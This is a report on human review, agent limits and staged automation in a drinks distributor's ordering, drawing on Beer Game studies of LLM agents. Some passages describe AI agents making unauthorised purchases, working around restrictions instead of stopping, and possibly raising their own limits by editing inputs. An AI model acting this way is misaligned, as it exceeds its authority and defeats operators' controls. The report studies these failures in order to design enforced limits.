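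A more recent field study, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, found that drivers on a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it contradicted their own experience or what other drivers were doing. In another study summarised there, on financial advice, people's initial aversion to algorithms disappeared quickly.

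Much of this research is about how to make people use algorithms more. Daschner and Obermaier object in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that it has largely ignored the risk of people following bad advice. The distributor selects recommendations for review because they are likely to be wrong, so its reviewers are at greater risk of following bad advice than of rejecting good advice.

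People also make mistakes when they combine advice with what they already know. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) describes a working paper on radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they overlooked that both partly rested on the same evidence. The researchers found that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

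A planner who notices that juice sales jumped last week may take the software's higher forecast as confirmation, even though the software raised it because of the same jump. This double counting is called correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a mathematical model of when AI advice helps people and when it makes their decisions worse.

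In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. People tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. This habit, which can look like either too much trust in the algorithm or too little, raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

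Suppose Ana always enters the midpoint between the software's forecast and her own. The software forecasts 50 cases of juice, but she knows of a promotion that will raise demand to 90. She enters 70, which leaves out half of the promotion's effect. The following week the software forecasts 50 again, and she has only a feeling that demand will be 60. She enters 55, which adds noise to a sound forecast. She seems to trust the software too much in the first week and too little in the second, though she used the same method in both. Telling her to trust it more would improve her forecast in the ordinary week but worsen it in the promotion week.

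Showing people where their knowledge added something made their predictions more accurate. As an earlier section mentioned, error fell by 25% when the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them. In a further experiment, error fell by 34% when the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards changing the prediction based only on their private information. The participants were online volunteers predicting demand in made-up scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to working planners, but a list of inputs is easy to add to a screen.

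Fuller explanations are less certain to help. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied a large fashion company and concluded that people may make worse decisions with an algorithm they can interpret. Telling people how well an algorithm has performed looks more promising. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* describes two field experiments in which managers placed better orders after learning an ordering system's track record. Giving them both the good and the bad results helped.

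### What the planner should see

For an order of juice that may or may not need to cover a half-price promotion, the screen could show:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Half-price promotion planned; the deepest past discount is 20% |
| Inputs the software used | Past sales, 48 cases in stock, 25 on the way, two-week lead time |
| Information it lacks | Customers' emails, news about competitors |
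| Fact to find out | Has the customer confirmed the dates and the price? |
| Option A: order 100 | Loses $600 if the promotion happens |
| Option B: order 300 | Costs $200 if it doesn't happen |
| None of these | Enter another action and the reason for it |
| Past accuracy | Typical weekly error of 16 cases; no record for half-price promotions |
| If nobody answers | The software orders 100 at noon on Wednesday |

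The options show what happens with and without the promotion instead of a single expected cost. Calculating an expected cost would require the probability of the promotion, which is the one input the software lacks and the planner can get by asking the customer. If she can't reach the customer, she can use her own estimate. Ordering 300 has the lower expected cost if she thinks the promotion is more than 25% likely, or more than 75% likely if leftover juice would spoil.

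The screen should not have an option ticked in advance, because a planner in a hurry will confirm whatever is ticked. Some designs go further and hide the software's answer until the person has given her own, which Faas and colleagues mention as a way to encourage more careful thought. The drawback for planners is that once Ana has given a forecast, she can average it with the software's. Asking her how many cases to add, and why, avoids this.

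Shorter messages probably work better. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study of an app that warns people before their bank account runs out of money, which found that simpler warnings got more of them to act. If the software explains a forecast, the planner should know what the explanation means. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that it describes how the model behaves and doesn't prove why sales changed. For example, a model that attributes extra juice sales to a holiday may have missed a heatwave in the same week.

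Their design, which nobody has yet tested with working planners, lets a reviewer accept, adjust, defer or escalate a forecast. Planners need all four options. If Ana couldn't defer, for example, she would have to guess before the supermarket called back. Every deferred order should have a deadline, though, so that it doesn't expire without a decision.

### What the record should keep

When a planner changes an order, most systems can store the new quantity and her name. That isn't enough to tell later whether the change was a good one. For each reviewed order, the distributor should keep:

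- the original recommendation, with the versions of the data and the model behind it
- the reason for the flag
- every option on the screen, including any the software had left out
- the planner's choice, her reason and her evidence, such as the customer's email
- who approved the order and when
- when the software sent it and when the supplier confirmed it

The list of options matters because a bad choice can have two causes. If Ana ordered 100 cases when 300 would have been right, she may have misjudged the promotion, or the screen may never have offered 300. The distributor would need to address the first problem by talking to Ana and the second by repairing the software.

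Recording the original recommendation matters for a similar reason. If the record keeps only the final order of 140 cases, nobody can work out whether raising it from 100 was an improvement.

Reasons are useful only if planners give real ones, and they soon start filling a compulsory text box with "ok" and "as discussed". A short list works better, with entries such as customer promotion, supplier delay, wrong stock count and lack of space, followed by a box for the particular fact. If giving a reason takes 20 seconds, doing so for 600 checks a week would take a little over three hours, which is enough time for 20 more checks. The distributor should therefore ask for a reason only when a planner changes something or uses the exit. A later section explains how to find out whether a planner who accepts a recommendation read the screen first.

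Approving an order and sending it should be separate steps. Ana can't see what the other four planners have approved for the same supplier, so the software needs to check the supplier's total before it sends her order for 300 cases. Separating the steps also prevents the common mistake of assuming that an approved order has gone out when the transmission failed.

A delay between approval and execution creates a risk because conditions can change. If Ana approves an order for 300 cases on Monday and the supermarket cancels its promotion on Tuesday, the software shouldn't automatically send the cases on Wednesday. Her approval should apply only to the facts she saw. If one of them changes enough to alter the recommendation noticeably, the software should return the order to her with the change marked.

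## Limits for AI agents that place orders themselves

In the systems described so far, software recommends an order and a fixed rule or a person releases it. An AI agent can do the whole task. It is a program in which a large language model reads emails and stock records, chooses a quantity and sends the order to the supplier.

This makes orders less predictable in two ways. The distributor's ordering formula recommends 100 cases of juice every time it is given the same stock, forecast and settings. A language model generates its answers partly at random, so with the same inputs it might order 100 cases on one run and 130 on the next. Agents also react to one another. If the juice supplier has an agent too, that agent may take an order for 130 cases as a sign of rising sales and order more from the bottler.

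### The Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) studied both effects with the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how much to produce, and the others decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and delivery takes two more. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.

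In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. The retailer runs short and orders more. Nothing extra arrives for three weeks, so the retailer raises its order again, forgetting the cases already on the way. The wholesaler sees orders climb well above eight and raises its own order further. The bullwhip effect is this growth in order swings from the retailer back to the factory.

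Long and colleagues replaced all four players with agents and ran the same game 30 times for each setup. The best setup cost 80% less on average than student teams at Georgia Tech. It used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, told each agent what customers were currently buying and limited its spending. (One results table lists the same figures under an older Qwen model.)

The student average is a weak benchmark because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. The eleven teams spent an average of $3,207 over 20 weeks, but the median team spent $1,735. GPT-5 mini, without any of the extra help, averaged $2,142, a third below the student average, but seven of the eleven teams spent less. The best Qwen setup averaged $652, less than any student team.

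### How far identical runs diverged

The agents' averages also hide a wide spread. These are the results over 25 weeks, with the same customer demand in every run:

| Setup | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
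| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with special training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

A company that tried GPT-5 mini once might have seen a cost well below $3,927 and concluded that the agent was safe. Another run under the same conditions could have cost more than twice the average.

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues define an "agent bullwhip", which concerns how much the same week's order varies between repeated games:

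agent bullwhip ratio = variance of a company's order in one week across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order in that week across runs

A ratio above 1 means the instability grows on its way up the chain. Suppose the retailer's orders in week 15 have a standard deviation of one case across the 30 runs, and the wholesaler's have a standard deviation of three. The variances are 1 and 9, so the ratio is 9. In the Qwen games, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs in week 15, while the distributor's and factory's differed a great deal. The differences also grew from week to week. They persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand can't have caused them.

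### Why voting didn't help and a spending limit did

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The runs still differed widely, and using the median answer instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the models lacked a sound way of ordering. They overreacted to shortages and neglected goods already on the way, and voting among 100 answers does not correct a mistake they share. This explains the poor orders better than it explains the differences between runs. Those differences have more to do with the random error that remains after voting, which the supply chain then amplifies.

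Long and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which each company orders up to a stock target. The variance of orders grows at each stage by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the target covers, and λ is the share of each forecast error that goes into the next forecast. With the juice settings (θ = 3 and λ = 0.2), Γ is 2.6. If every company's target has a random error with a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of 1.4 cases and the factory's at least 7.5. If voting halved the random error, it would halve both figures, but the factory's orders would still vary more than five times as much as the retailer's. The model allows negative orders, which real companies can't place, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

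A spending limit worked better. It capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped the agent from over-ordering week after week. In the 20-week games, average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. They fell by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, whose costs were already low, but over 25 weeks the limit cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. A real company would have to set the limit from a forecast, because it doesn't know total demand in advance.

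Qwen's costs fell the most when the researchers trained one shared model on games played by all four companies, so that it learned from the costs that followed its orders. When they instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The distributor should therefore be wary of a vendor's promise that an agent will learn from the distributor's own results, at least if its suppliers use agents too.

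### Tests of newer models

Two tests from November 2026 used newer models than Long and colleagues did. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a four-company chain for 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. Retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a textbook formula. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought in large lots, although the game had no fixed cost per order to justify this.

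Repeated games also gave different results here. With GPT-6 Luna and identical demand, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in another. Each condition had only three demand sequences, which Amar warns is too few to show how a particular model responds to a disruption.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested larger models in a version of the Beer Game with an import port. On day 11, all four companies received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Unlike in *MANGO Arena*, the agents' orders in normal weather varied less than customer demand at every company. The agents knew the range of possible demand, which probably helped.

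The warning made them less steady:

| Who orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered after the warning and a 70% update | Effect of the warning system on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that adds the expected shortage | 593 | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33 | +169 |

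With only ten demand sequences, only the last two cost increases are clearly larger than chance would explain. But even in normal weather, no model beat the formula. All four models ran with low reasoning effort, and higher effort might improve their results.

People might do no better than the agents in *MANGO Arena*, though human teams have yet to play the same games. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents produced a bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than people's had in earlier experiments. Agents also struggle with tasks other than ordering. In *RetailBench* (2026), seven models ran a simulated supermarket for 180 days, including its prices, suppliers and stock. Only a few stayed in business throughout, and one reason for the poor results was that agents didn't gather all the relevant evidence before deciding.

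### What approving orders one at a time can miss

The typhoon experiment shows why a planner could approve every order and still miss the problem. Under Sonnet, the retailer ordered about one extra unit a day during the warning, beyond its usual four. One of its stated reasons, "to build a small buffer", sounds sensible. But the port didn't supply the retailer or the wholesaler directly, and their extra orders drained the importer's stock just before the closure. When the port did close after a 70% update, the importer's unfilled orders over the whole run were three times what they would have been without the warning.

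The same could happen across the distributor's own orders. If a storm warning led its agents to add 10% to every order, the average order would rise from $900 to $990. No planner would question a $990 order on a list, but the distributor would spend an extra $1.8 million that week.

Planners therefore need to check totals across sites and weeks as well as single orders. For the juice, a planner can divide the variance of the agent's weekly orders by the variance of shops' purchases. The distributor's formula would give a ratio of about 2.6, so a ratio of 3 is not a concern. If shops' purchases have a standard deviation of 20 cases and the agent's orders have one of 60, the ratio is 9, and someone should find out why.

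Having a second agent check the first may not be enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often because responsibility was spread among them. The study covered software and consulting tasks, not supply chains.

### Limits outside the agent's control

Written instructions reduce unwanted purchases but don't prevent them all. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents with and without a written policy on what each customer would let them buy without asking. The policy reduced unauthorised purchases with every model, but some remained, especially with the models that had made the most unauthorised purchases without it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping, though the report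 didn't concern supply chains.

The ordering system should therefore enforce the limits. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the language model proposes an action, such as modifying an order or issuing a refund, and a separate program decides whether to allow it. The program can take into account earlier actions, whether someone has authorised this one, and whether the agent has already tried it.

At the distributor, the agent should submit its order to the purchasing system and have no login for the supplier's system. It also shouldn't be able to email suppliers freely, because a supplier may treat "please send 300 cases" as an order. It must not be able to edit the forecast or settings that determine its order limits, because it could otherwise raise a limit by raising the forecast.

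The limits might be:

| Limit | Setting | If an agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Order change | 80% to 150% of the formula's order | The formula's order goes out, and a planner sees both figures |
| Spending | Over any seven days, 110% of the formula's total for the agent's items | The agent can place only the formula's orders |
| Total exposure | All agents together: $360,000 a week above or below the formula | The formula's orders go out, and one person reviews the difference |

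The order-change limit compares the agent's order with the formula's, because comparing it with the agent's own last order would let orders drift. If the juice agent could raise its order by half each week, it could go from 50 cases to 253 in four weeks. The formula counts goods on the way, so when the agent over-orders one week, the formula recommends less the next. With steady demand, an agent that always ordered the maximum, 150% of the formula's recommendation, would never exceed the stock target by more than 25 cases.

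The lower limit has to be tighter. An agent that always ordered half of the formula's amount would end up about 50 cases below target, more than twice the juice's safety stock of 23. With a lower limit of 80%, the shortfall would stay below 13 cases.

The spending limit covers purchases the formula never recommended, such as a second order from another supplier. It should apply to a rolling period, because if it reset each Monday, an agent could spend one week's allowance on Sunday night and the next week's on Monday morning.

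If the storm warning added 10% to every order, each order would still be within its range and each agent just within its budget. Only the limit on total exposure, set here at 2% of weekly purchases, would stop the extra $1.8 million in orders. This limit applies in addition to the supplier totals set for ordinary software in an earlier section.

These limits will also stop some good orders, but that is reasonable when the orders are unusual. If a supermarket confirms a half-price promotion that needs 300 cases, the agent can order only 150 until a planner adds the promotion to the forecast.

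Approval rules can flag more orders than people have time to review. *SARC* (2026) simulated purchasing by an agent whose reward rose with its spending, so it had a reason to break the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed review, and spending of €475,000 within 24 hours was supposed to slow the agent down. On the simulation's figures, about 27 orders in every 1,000 would exceed €50,000 and 135 would go to a first-time supplier. Allowing for overlap, people would have to review 158. At that rate, the distributor's planners would have about 3,160 orders to review each week, but they can check only 600.

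An agent may also fail to return an order. In *MANGO Arena*, 22 of one model's 288 requests failed in the first round, and the game treated each failure as an order of zero. Amar now records failed requests separately from the agents' decisions. If the juice agent returns no valid order, the distributor should send the formula's order and log the failure, because treating the missing order as zero would leave it a week's supply short.

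The distributor could avoid many of these problems by using the language model to help design an ordering policy, instead of asking it for a new order each period. *SabreAgent* (2026) takes this approach and chooses the final policy by testing on simulated demand. If that policy is an ordinary formula, the same inputs will always produce the same order, and the distributor can test and review the formula before using it.

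### What people still approve

Most public claims about ordering agents come from companies that sell them. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) give more detail about a system they built and tried with a large supermarket chain. Its six agents forecast demand, monitor stock, prepare purchase orders, deal with suppliers, plan deliveries to shops and report exceptions. Managers review the forecasts and approve every purchase order and delivery plan before it takes effect, so this is control in Boute and Van Mieghem's sense.

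The purchasing agent flags an item for closer review if the item's forecast has a confidence score below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. In one sample run worth $30,203, it flagged rice because the usual supplier had become unreliable and the alternative cost 10.9% more. It also flagged avocados because a promotion had raised demand by 52%.

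These rules are useful, but they are part of the agent's written instructions, and the agent itself decides whether an item meets them. The purchasing system could easily calculate the jump in demand instead. The published instructions list stock, forecasts and supplier details but not goods already on order. Unless the stock figures include those goods, the agent could make the same mistake as Beer Game players.

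Experienced managers rated Flowr's purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and its delivery plans 4.6. Its delivery routes were 16% shorter than those in manual plans. The ratings measure whether the orders looked right to managers, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the shops then sold and threw away. Flowr was a proof of concept, and Bandara and colleagues report no period in which it ordered unattended.

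The best account from an operator is *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Chinese online retailer JD.com and academic co-authors. It describes an agent deployed at the company that analyses sales and stock and gives staff plans and reports. JD.com says that weekly data work fell by about 40% and that the share of demand filled from stock rose by 2% to 3%. The company built the system itself and compared results from before and after its introduction, so other changes may account for part of the gain.

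Some agents deal with suppliers directly. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes software from Duvo.ai, whose clients include the British health-food chain Holland & Barrett. According to Duvo.ai, its agent reads suppliers' price proposals, estimates a fair range from the costs of materials, labour and transport, and accepts or rejects the price for each product. It brings in a person when a supplier is angry or rejects too many offers. A supplier won't complain when the agent accepts a price that is too high, so a retailer should also have someone check a sample of the acceptances.

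Blue Yonder, a large planning software company, goes further in its marketing. In *Blue Yonder redesigns supply chain operations around AI agents* (2026), SiliconANGLE's coverage of an event that Blue Yonder sponsored, the company's executives describe people setting objectives and limits while agents act, with fewer steps for people to confirm. On its product page *AI agents for supply chain*, Blue Yonder promises agents that resolve disruptions without waiting for a person and whose actions are "logged and reversible". A buyer should ask whether "reversible" covers orders that a supplier has already received.

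## Testing a decision class before it runs automatically, and withdrawing it

Suppose the distributor buys a new forecasting program and wants it to take over 1,000 drinks orders a week, including the juice, from the current program and place them without review. Bad forecasts could empty the shelves or fill the warehouse within weeks, so the distributor should expand the new program's use in stages and be able to reverse each one.

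### Five stages

| Stage | Orders the new program controls | What the distributor needs to see before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | None | Lower costs than the current program over a full year, with no disastrous weeks |
| Recommendations recorded but not used | None | Four weeks without a missing or malformed order, and an explanation for the largest disagreements with the current program |
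| Approval of every order | 80 a week | No serious error in 600 checks, and planners' changes that no longer improve results on average |
| Approval of a random sample | 800 a week, of which planners check 80 | Costs no higher than for the 200 drinks orders left with the current program |
| Automatic execution with audit | 900 a week, with 18 random checks | No trigger for withdrawal |

The 80 checks a week would replace the least valuable checks that planners now make, which are worth $36 each. The full 600 checks would therefore cost the distributor up to about $22,000 in other errors it misses.

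In a replay, the new program works through last year week by week, using only the data available at the time, while a simulation tracks the stock its orders would have produced. The simulation also has to allow for past stockouts. When Alibaba tested an ordering program for its shopping site Tmall, it allowed for them by estimating a full day's demand from the time a product sold out (Xie, Hao and colleagues, *DeepStock*, 2026).

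Demand can also depend on stock levels. On a shopping site, stock close to the customer means earlier delivery, which can attract more buyers. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) proposes replaying past visits to product pages and simulating how each customer would have responded to different stock. The distributor has no record of such visits, so it should trust a replay least when the new program would have held far more or far less stock than the warehouse ever did.

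If the new program is an AI agent, the distributor should run each replay several times, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues for testing the agent's steps as well as its answer. For example, an agent might order a sensible 100 cases even though it read the wrong supplier's lead time. The paper also reports that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover matters such as security and resilience, so the distributor should include a few faults in the replays, such as a stock feed that returns nothing.

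Recording live recommendations shows whether the program works with real data feeds, but the distributor can't add up the recorded orders as if it had placed them. Suppose the new program recommends 140 cases of juice and the current one orders 100. The following Monday, stock is 40 cases lower than the new program's order would have left it, so the new program recommends those 40 again.

Once orders go out, the distributor needs a fair comparison group. In July 2024, Alibaba tried its program on 10% of its imported products, chosen because their stock levels were a problem. The time their stock sat in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days relative to the other 90%. In April 2025, Alibaba extended the program to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. That left no imported products for comparison, so the researchers simulated what the old programs would have done. Compared with the simulation,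 the new program cut warehouse time by one day for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts.

The problem products had more room to improve, and products chosen at their worst also tend to recover without help. Either could explain much of the difference between 9.5 days and one day. Alibaba's program nevertheless handled all of its product-warehouse combinations, more than one million, by October 2025.

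*ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial at JD.com in which a new model ordered some products and the researchers matched them with similar products that the existing algorithm ordered. Matching can account only for differences the company has recorded, whereas random assignment also accounts for unrecorded ones. Thirty days would also be too short for the juice, because only orders from the first two Mondays would have run their full three weeks.

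### How little a clean record proves

Suppose planners check 600 orders and find no serious error, meaning one that would cost more than $1,000. If a share *p* of all orders is seriously wrong and errors are independent, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

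Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After 600 clean checks, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.5%, or up to 100 serious errors a week across 20,000 weekly orders. To lower the bound to one error a week, planners would need about 60,000 clean checks, which would take 100 weeks if they did nothing else and more than 14 years at 80 checks a week.

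The true number may well be lower than 100, but a clean record is weak evidence of that. If one order in 1,000 were seriously wrong, 600 checks would find no serious errors 55% of the time, and the distributor would then send out 20 seriously wrong orders a week. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on testing AI agents for dangerous abilities, makes the same distinction between evidence from single attempts and the risk over a long campaign of them.

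The 0.5% bound assumes that planners notice every serious error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked when they report "no serious adverse effects". If planners notice only 60% of serious errors, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 × 600), or 0.83%, which is up to 167 serious errors a week.

The bound also rises when errors come in groups. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* faced this problem because many children had the varnish several times, and a child who tolerates it once will probably tolerate it again. The researchers therefore calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 between treatments of the same child. Orders from one supplier are related in a similar way. With *m* checks per supplier and a correlation of *r*,

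effective number of checks = number of checks ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If the 600 checks cover ten orders from each of 60 suppliers, and the correlation between orders from the same supplier is 0.5, they provide only as much information as 109 independent checks. The bound is then 2.75%, or 550 orders a week.

Software also changes before anyone can collect enough evidence. Alibaba aims to retrain its program every six weeks. In that time, the distributor's planners could check at most 3,600 orders, which would not be enough to rule out 17 serious errors a week.

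Sampling therefore can't show that serious errors are rare enough, and the distributor has to limit what each one can cost:

upper bound on average weekly loss = orders a week × 3 ÷ *n* × largest possible loss per order

If all 20,000 orders ran automatically and each could cause a $5,000 loss, the bound would be $500,000 a week. For 800 drinks orders with a limit of $2,500 each, it is $10,000 a week. A spending limit doesn't cap the cost of a shortage, so the class also needs minimum quantities and should exclude items like the rubber seal. The limits on supplier totals still apply, because a sample from March can't include later data errors, such as a lead time mistyped in May.

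### Scoring planners' changes

Before it removes approval, the distributor needs to know whether planners' changes are improving the orders. The usual score is forecast value added, the measure behind the study of 147,000 forecasts:

forecast value added = average error of the software's forecast − average error of the planner's forecast

A positive score means the planner made the forecast more accurate, but she may still have reduced profit. Suppose three juices have the same costs as before, $3 for each case short and $1 for each case left over. The software forecasts 150 cases of each over three weeks and adds 23 cases of safety stock. A planner lowers all three forecasts to 130.

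| | Apple | Orange | Mango | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 120 | 125 | 195 | |
| Error of the software's forecast | 30 | 25 | 45 | 33.3 on average |
| Error of the planner's forecast | 10 | 5 | 65 | 26.7 on average |
| Cost with the software's stock of 173 | $53 | $48 | $66 | $167 |
| Cost with the planner's stock of 153 | $33 | $28 | $126 | $187 |

Her forecast value added is 6.7 cases, a 20% improvement, but she cost the distributor $20. The accuracy score counts a case short and a case left over equally, even though a case short costs three times as much.

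The distributor should therefore also compare the profit from each changed order with what the original recommendation would have earned. Suppose Ana raises an order from 100 cases of juice to 140, and demand over the three weeks turns out to be 200. The original order would have left the distributor 27 cases short, at a cost of $81. Her order leaves 13 cases over, at a cost of $13, so her change raised profit by $68.

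These scores are most useful when the distributor groups them by the reason for the change. In the supermarket study, cuts made after a stockout did far worse than other cuts, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

Scores for individual planners need more caution. If 12 of a planner's 20 changes improved the order, her true success rate could be from 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) found that this kind of measurement noise played a key role in comparisons of individual doctors with an algorithm. The paper also notes that people can have different preferences and still be equally good at reading the data. A planner who is blamed for every empty shelf will order more than one who isn't.

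### The comparison nobody sees

Ana's $68 was easy to calculate because stock was left over, so the sales record showed the full demand. Suppose Ben cuts the order from 100 cases to 60, which lowers the stock from 173 to 133, and all 133 sell. He saved the distributor $40 if demand was exactly 133, but cost it $120 if demand was 173 or more. The sales record is the same in both cases, and the order looks perfect because nothing was left over.

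Yes-or-no decisions can leave even less evidence. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine across many decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only when she acts, because without a biopsy there is no result. She then judges the machine by those cases alone, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

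The same thing can happen when the distributor's software recommends which new drinks to stock. Suppose a good program recommends 90% of the drinks that will sell and 10% of those that won't, while a poor program recommends 70% and 20%. The buyer doesn't know which kind she has. By Bayes' rule, each recommended drink that sells multiplies the odds that her program is the good one by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and each one that doesn't sell multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5.

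Suppose she has the good program, and only 20 of every 100 new drinks will sell. If she follows its advice on 100 drinks, she stocks 18 that sell and 8 that fail. These results multiply her odds that the program is good by (0.9 ÷ 0.7)¹⁸ × 0.5⁸, or about 0.36, so she trusts it less even though it is good. She never stocks the 72 drinks it correctly rejected, so she doesn't learn that they would have failed.

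Eventually she goes back to her own judgement and picks some drinks the program would have rejected. When they fail, she regains trust in the program and starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if good cases are rare enough, which in this example means fewer than about 23% of new drinks.

When more than about 44% of new drinks will sell, she may become permanently convinced that a poor program is better than she is. For example, if half will sell, following the poor program through 100 drinks gives her 35 successes and 10 failures, which multiplies the odds that it is the good program by about six. She never learns about the 15 good drinks it missed.

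In a press release from ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, de Véricourt says that people may be "simply not learning how to effectively use machines correctly". To an outsider, the buyer's wavering seems like a dislike of algorithms.

This argument is mathematical, and it would only partly apply to a buyer who kept track of rejected drinks. It also applies less to order quantities. When juice is left over at the end of a cycle, as it is three times out of four, the distributor can work out what a different order would have earned.

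Random assignment would provide the missing evidence in both cases. The distributor could stock five of every 100 new drinks at random, regardless of what the program recommends or the buyer thinks, with a first order of at most $200 each. For overrides, it could let the original recommendation stand in a random half of cases, but only where ignoring the planner would cost less than $50 even if she is right. The cost of a juice order has a standard deviation of about $35, so detecting an average difference of $5 would take about 770 orders in each group. If planners make 60 such overrides a week, the trial will last about half a year.

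A simulation can produce the comparison much faster. Baek and colleagues ran the automated method 100 times on each of the three products in their classroom game, using the same demand that the human players had faced.

In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment presented by Liang Xu, the store managers who mistimed orders also tended to inflate the recommended quantities. They followed the system less when it was more precise. The study calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers relied on the system when demand was hard to predict and on their own judgment when it looked easy.

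Li, Wang and Xu (2025) judge managers more favourably in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, which is probably a later account of the same experiment. A chain introduced a simple moving-average system in some of its shops. Service levels improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering each day. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and interviews suggest that they were anticipating rises in demand that the system had not yet detected.

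However, managers could change orders in the shops with the system, while the other shops carried on as before. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the system and the managers' changes. To find out whether the changes helped, the chain would have needed a third group of shops that used the system's orders unchanged.

### Testing the reviewers

Approval protects the distributor only if planners would notice a bad order. Evidence from other fields on whether people notice such errors is mixed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when the one displayed was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment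 in which a model's score didn't make people more accurate, because they anchored on it.

The distributor can measure how often its own planners catch errors by planting some, such as a doubled lead time or a missing promotion, in 12 of the 600 orders they check each week. If they catch 72 of the 120 planted errors over ten weeks, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 69%. The purchasing system must block orders with planted errors from reaching a supplier, even if a planner approves them. Planners should know about the tests but not which orders they involve.

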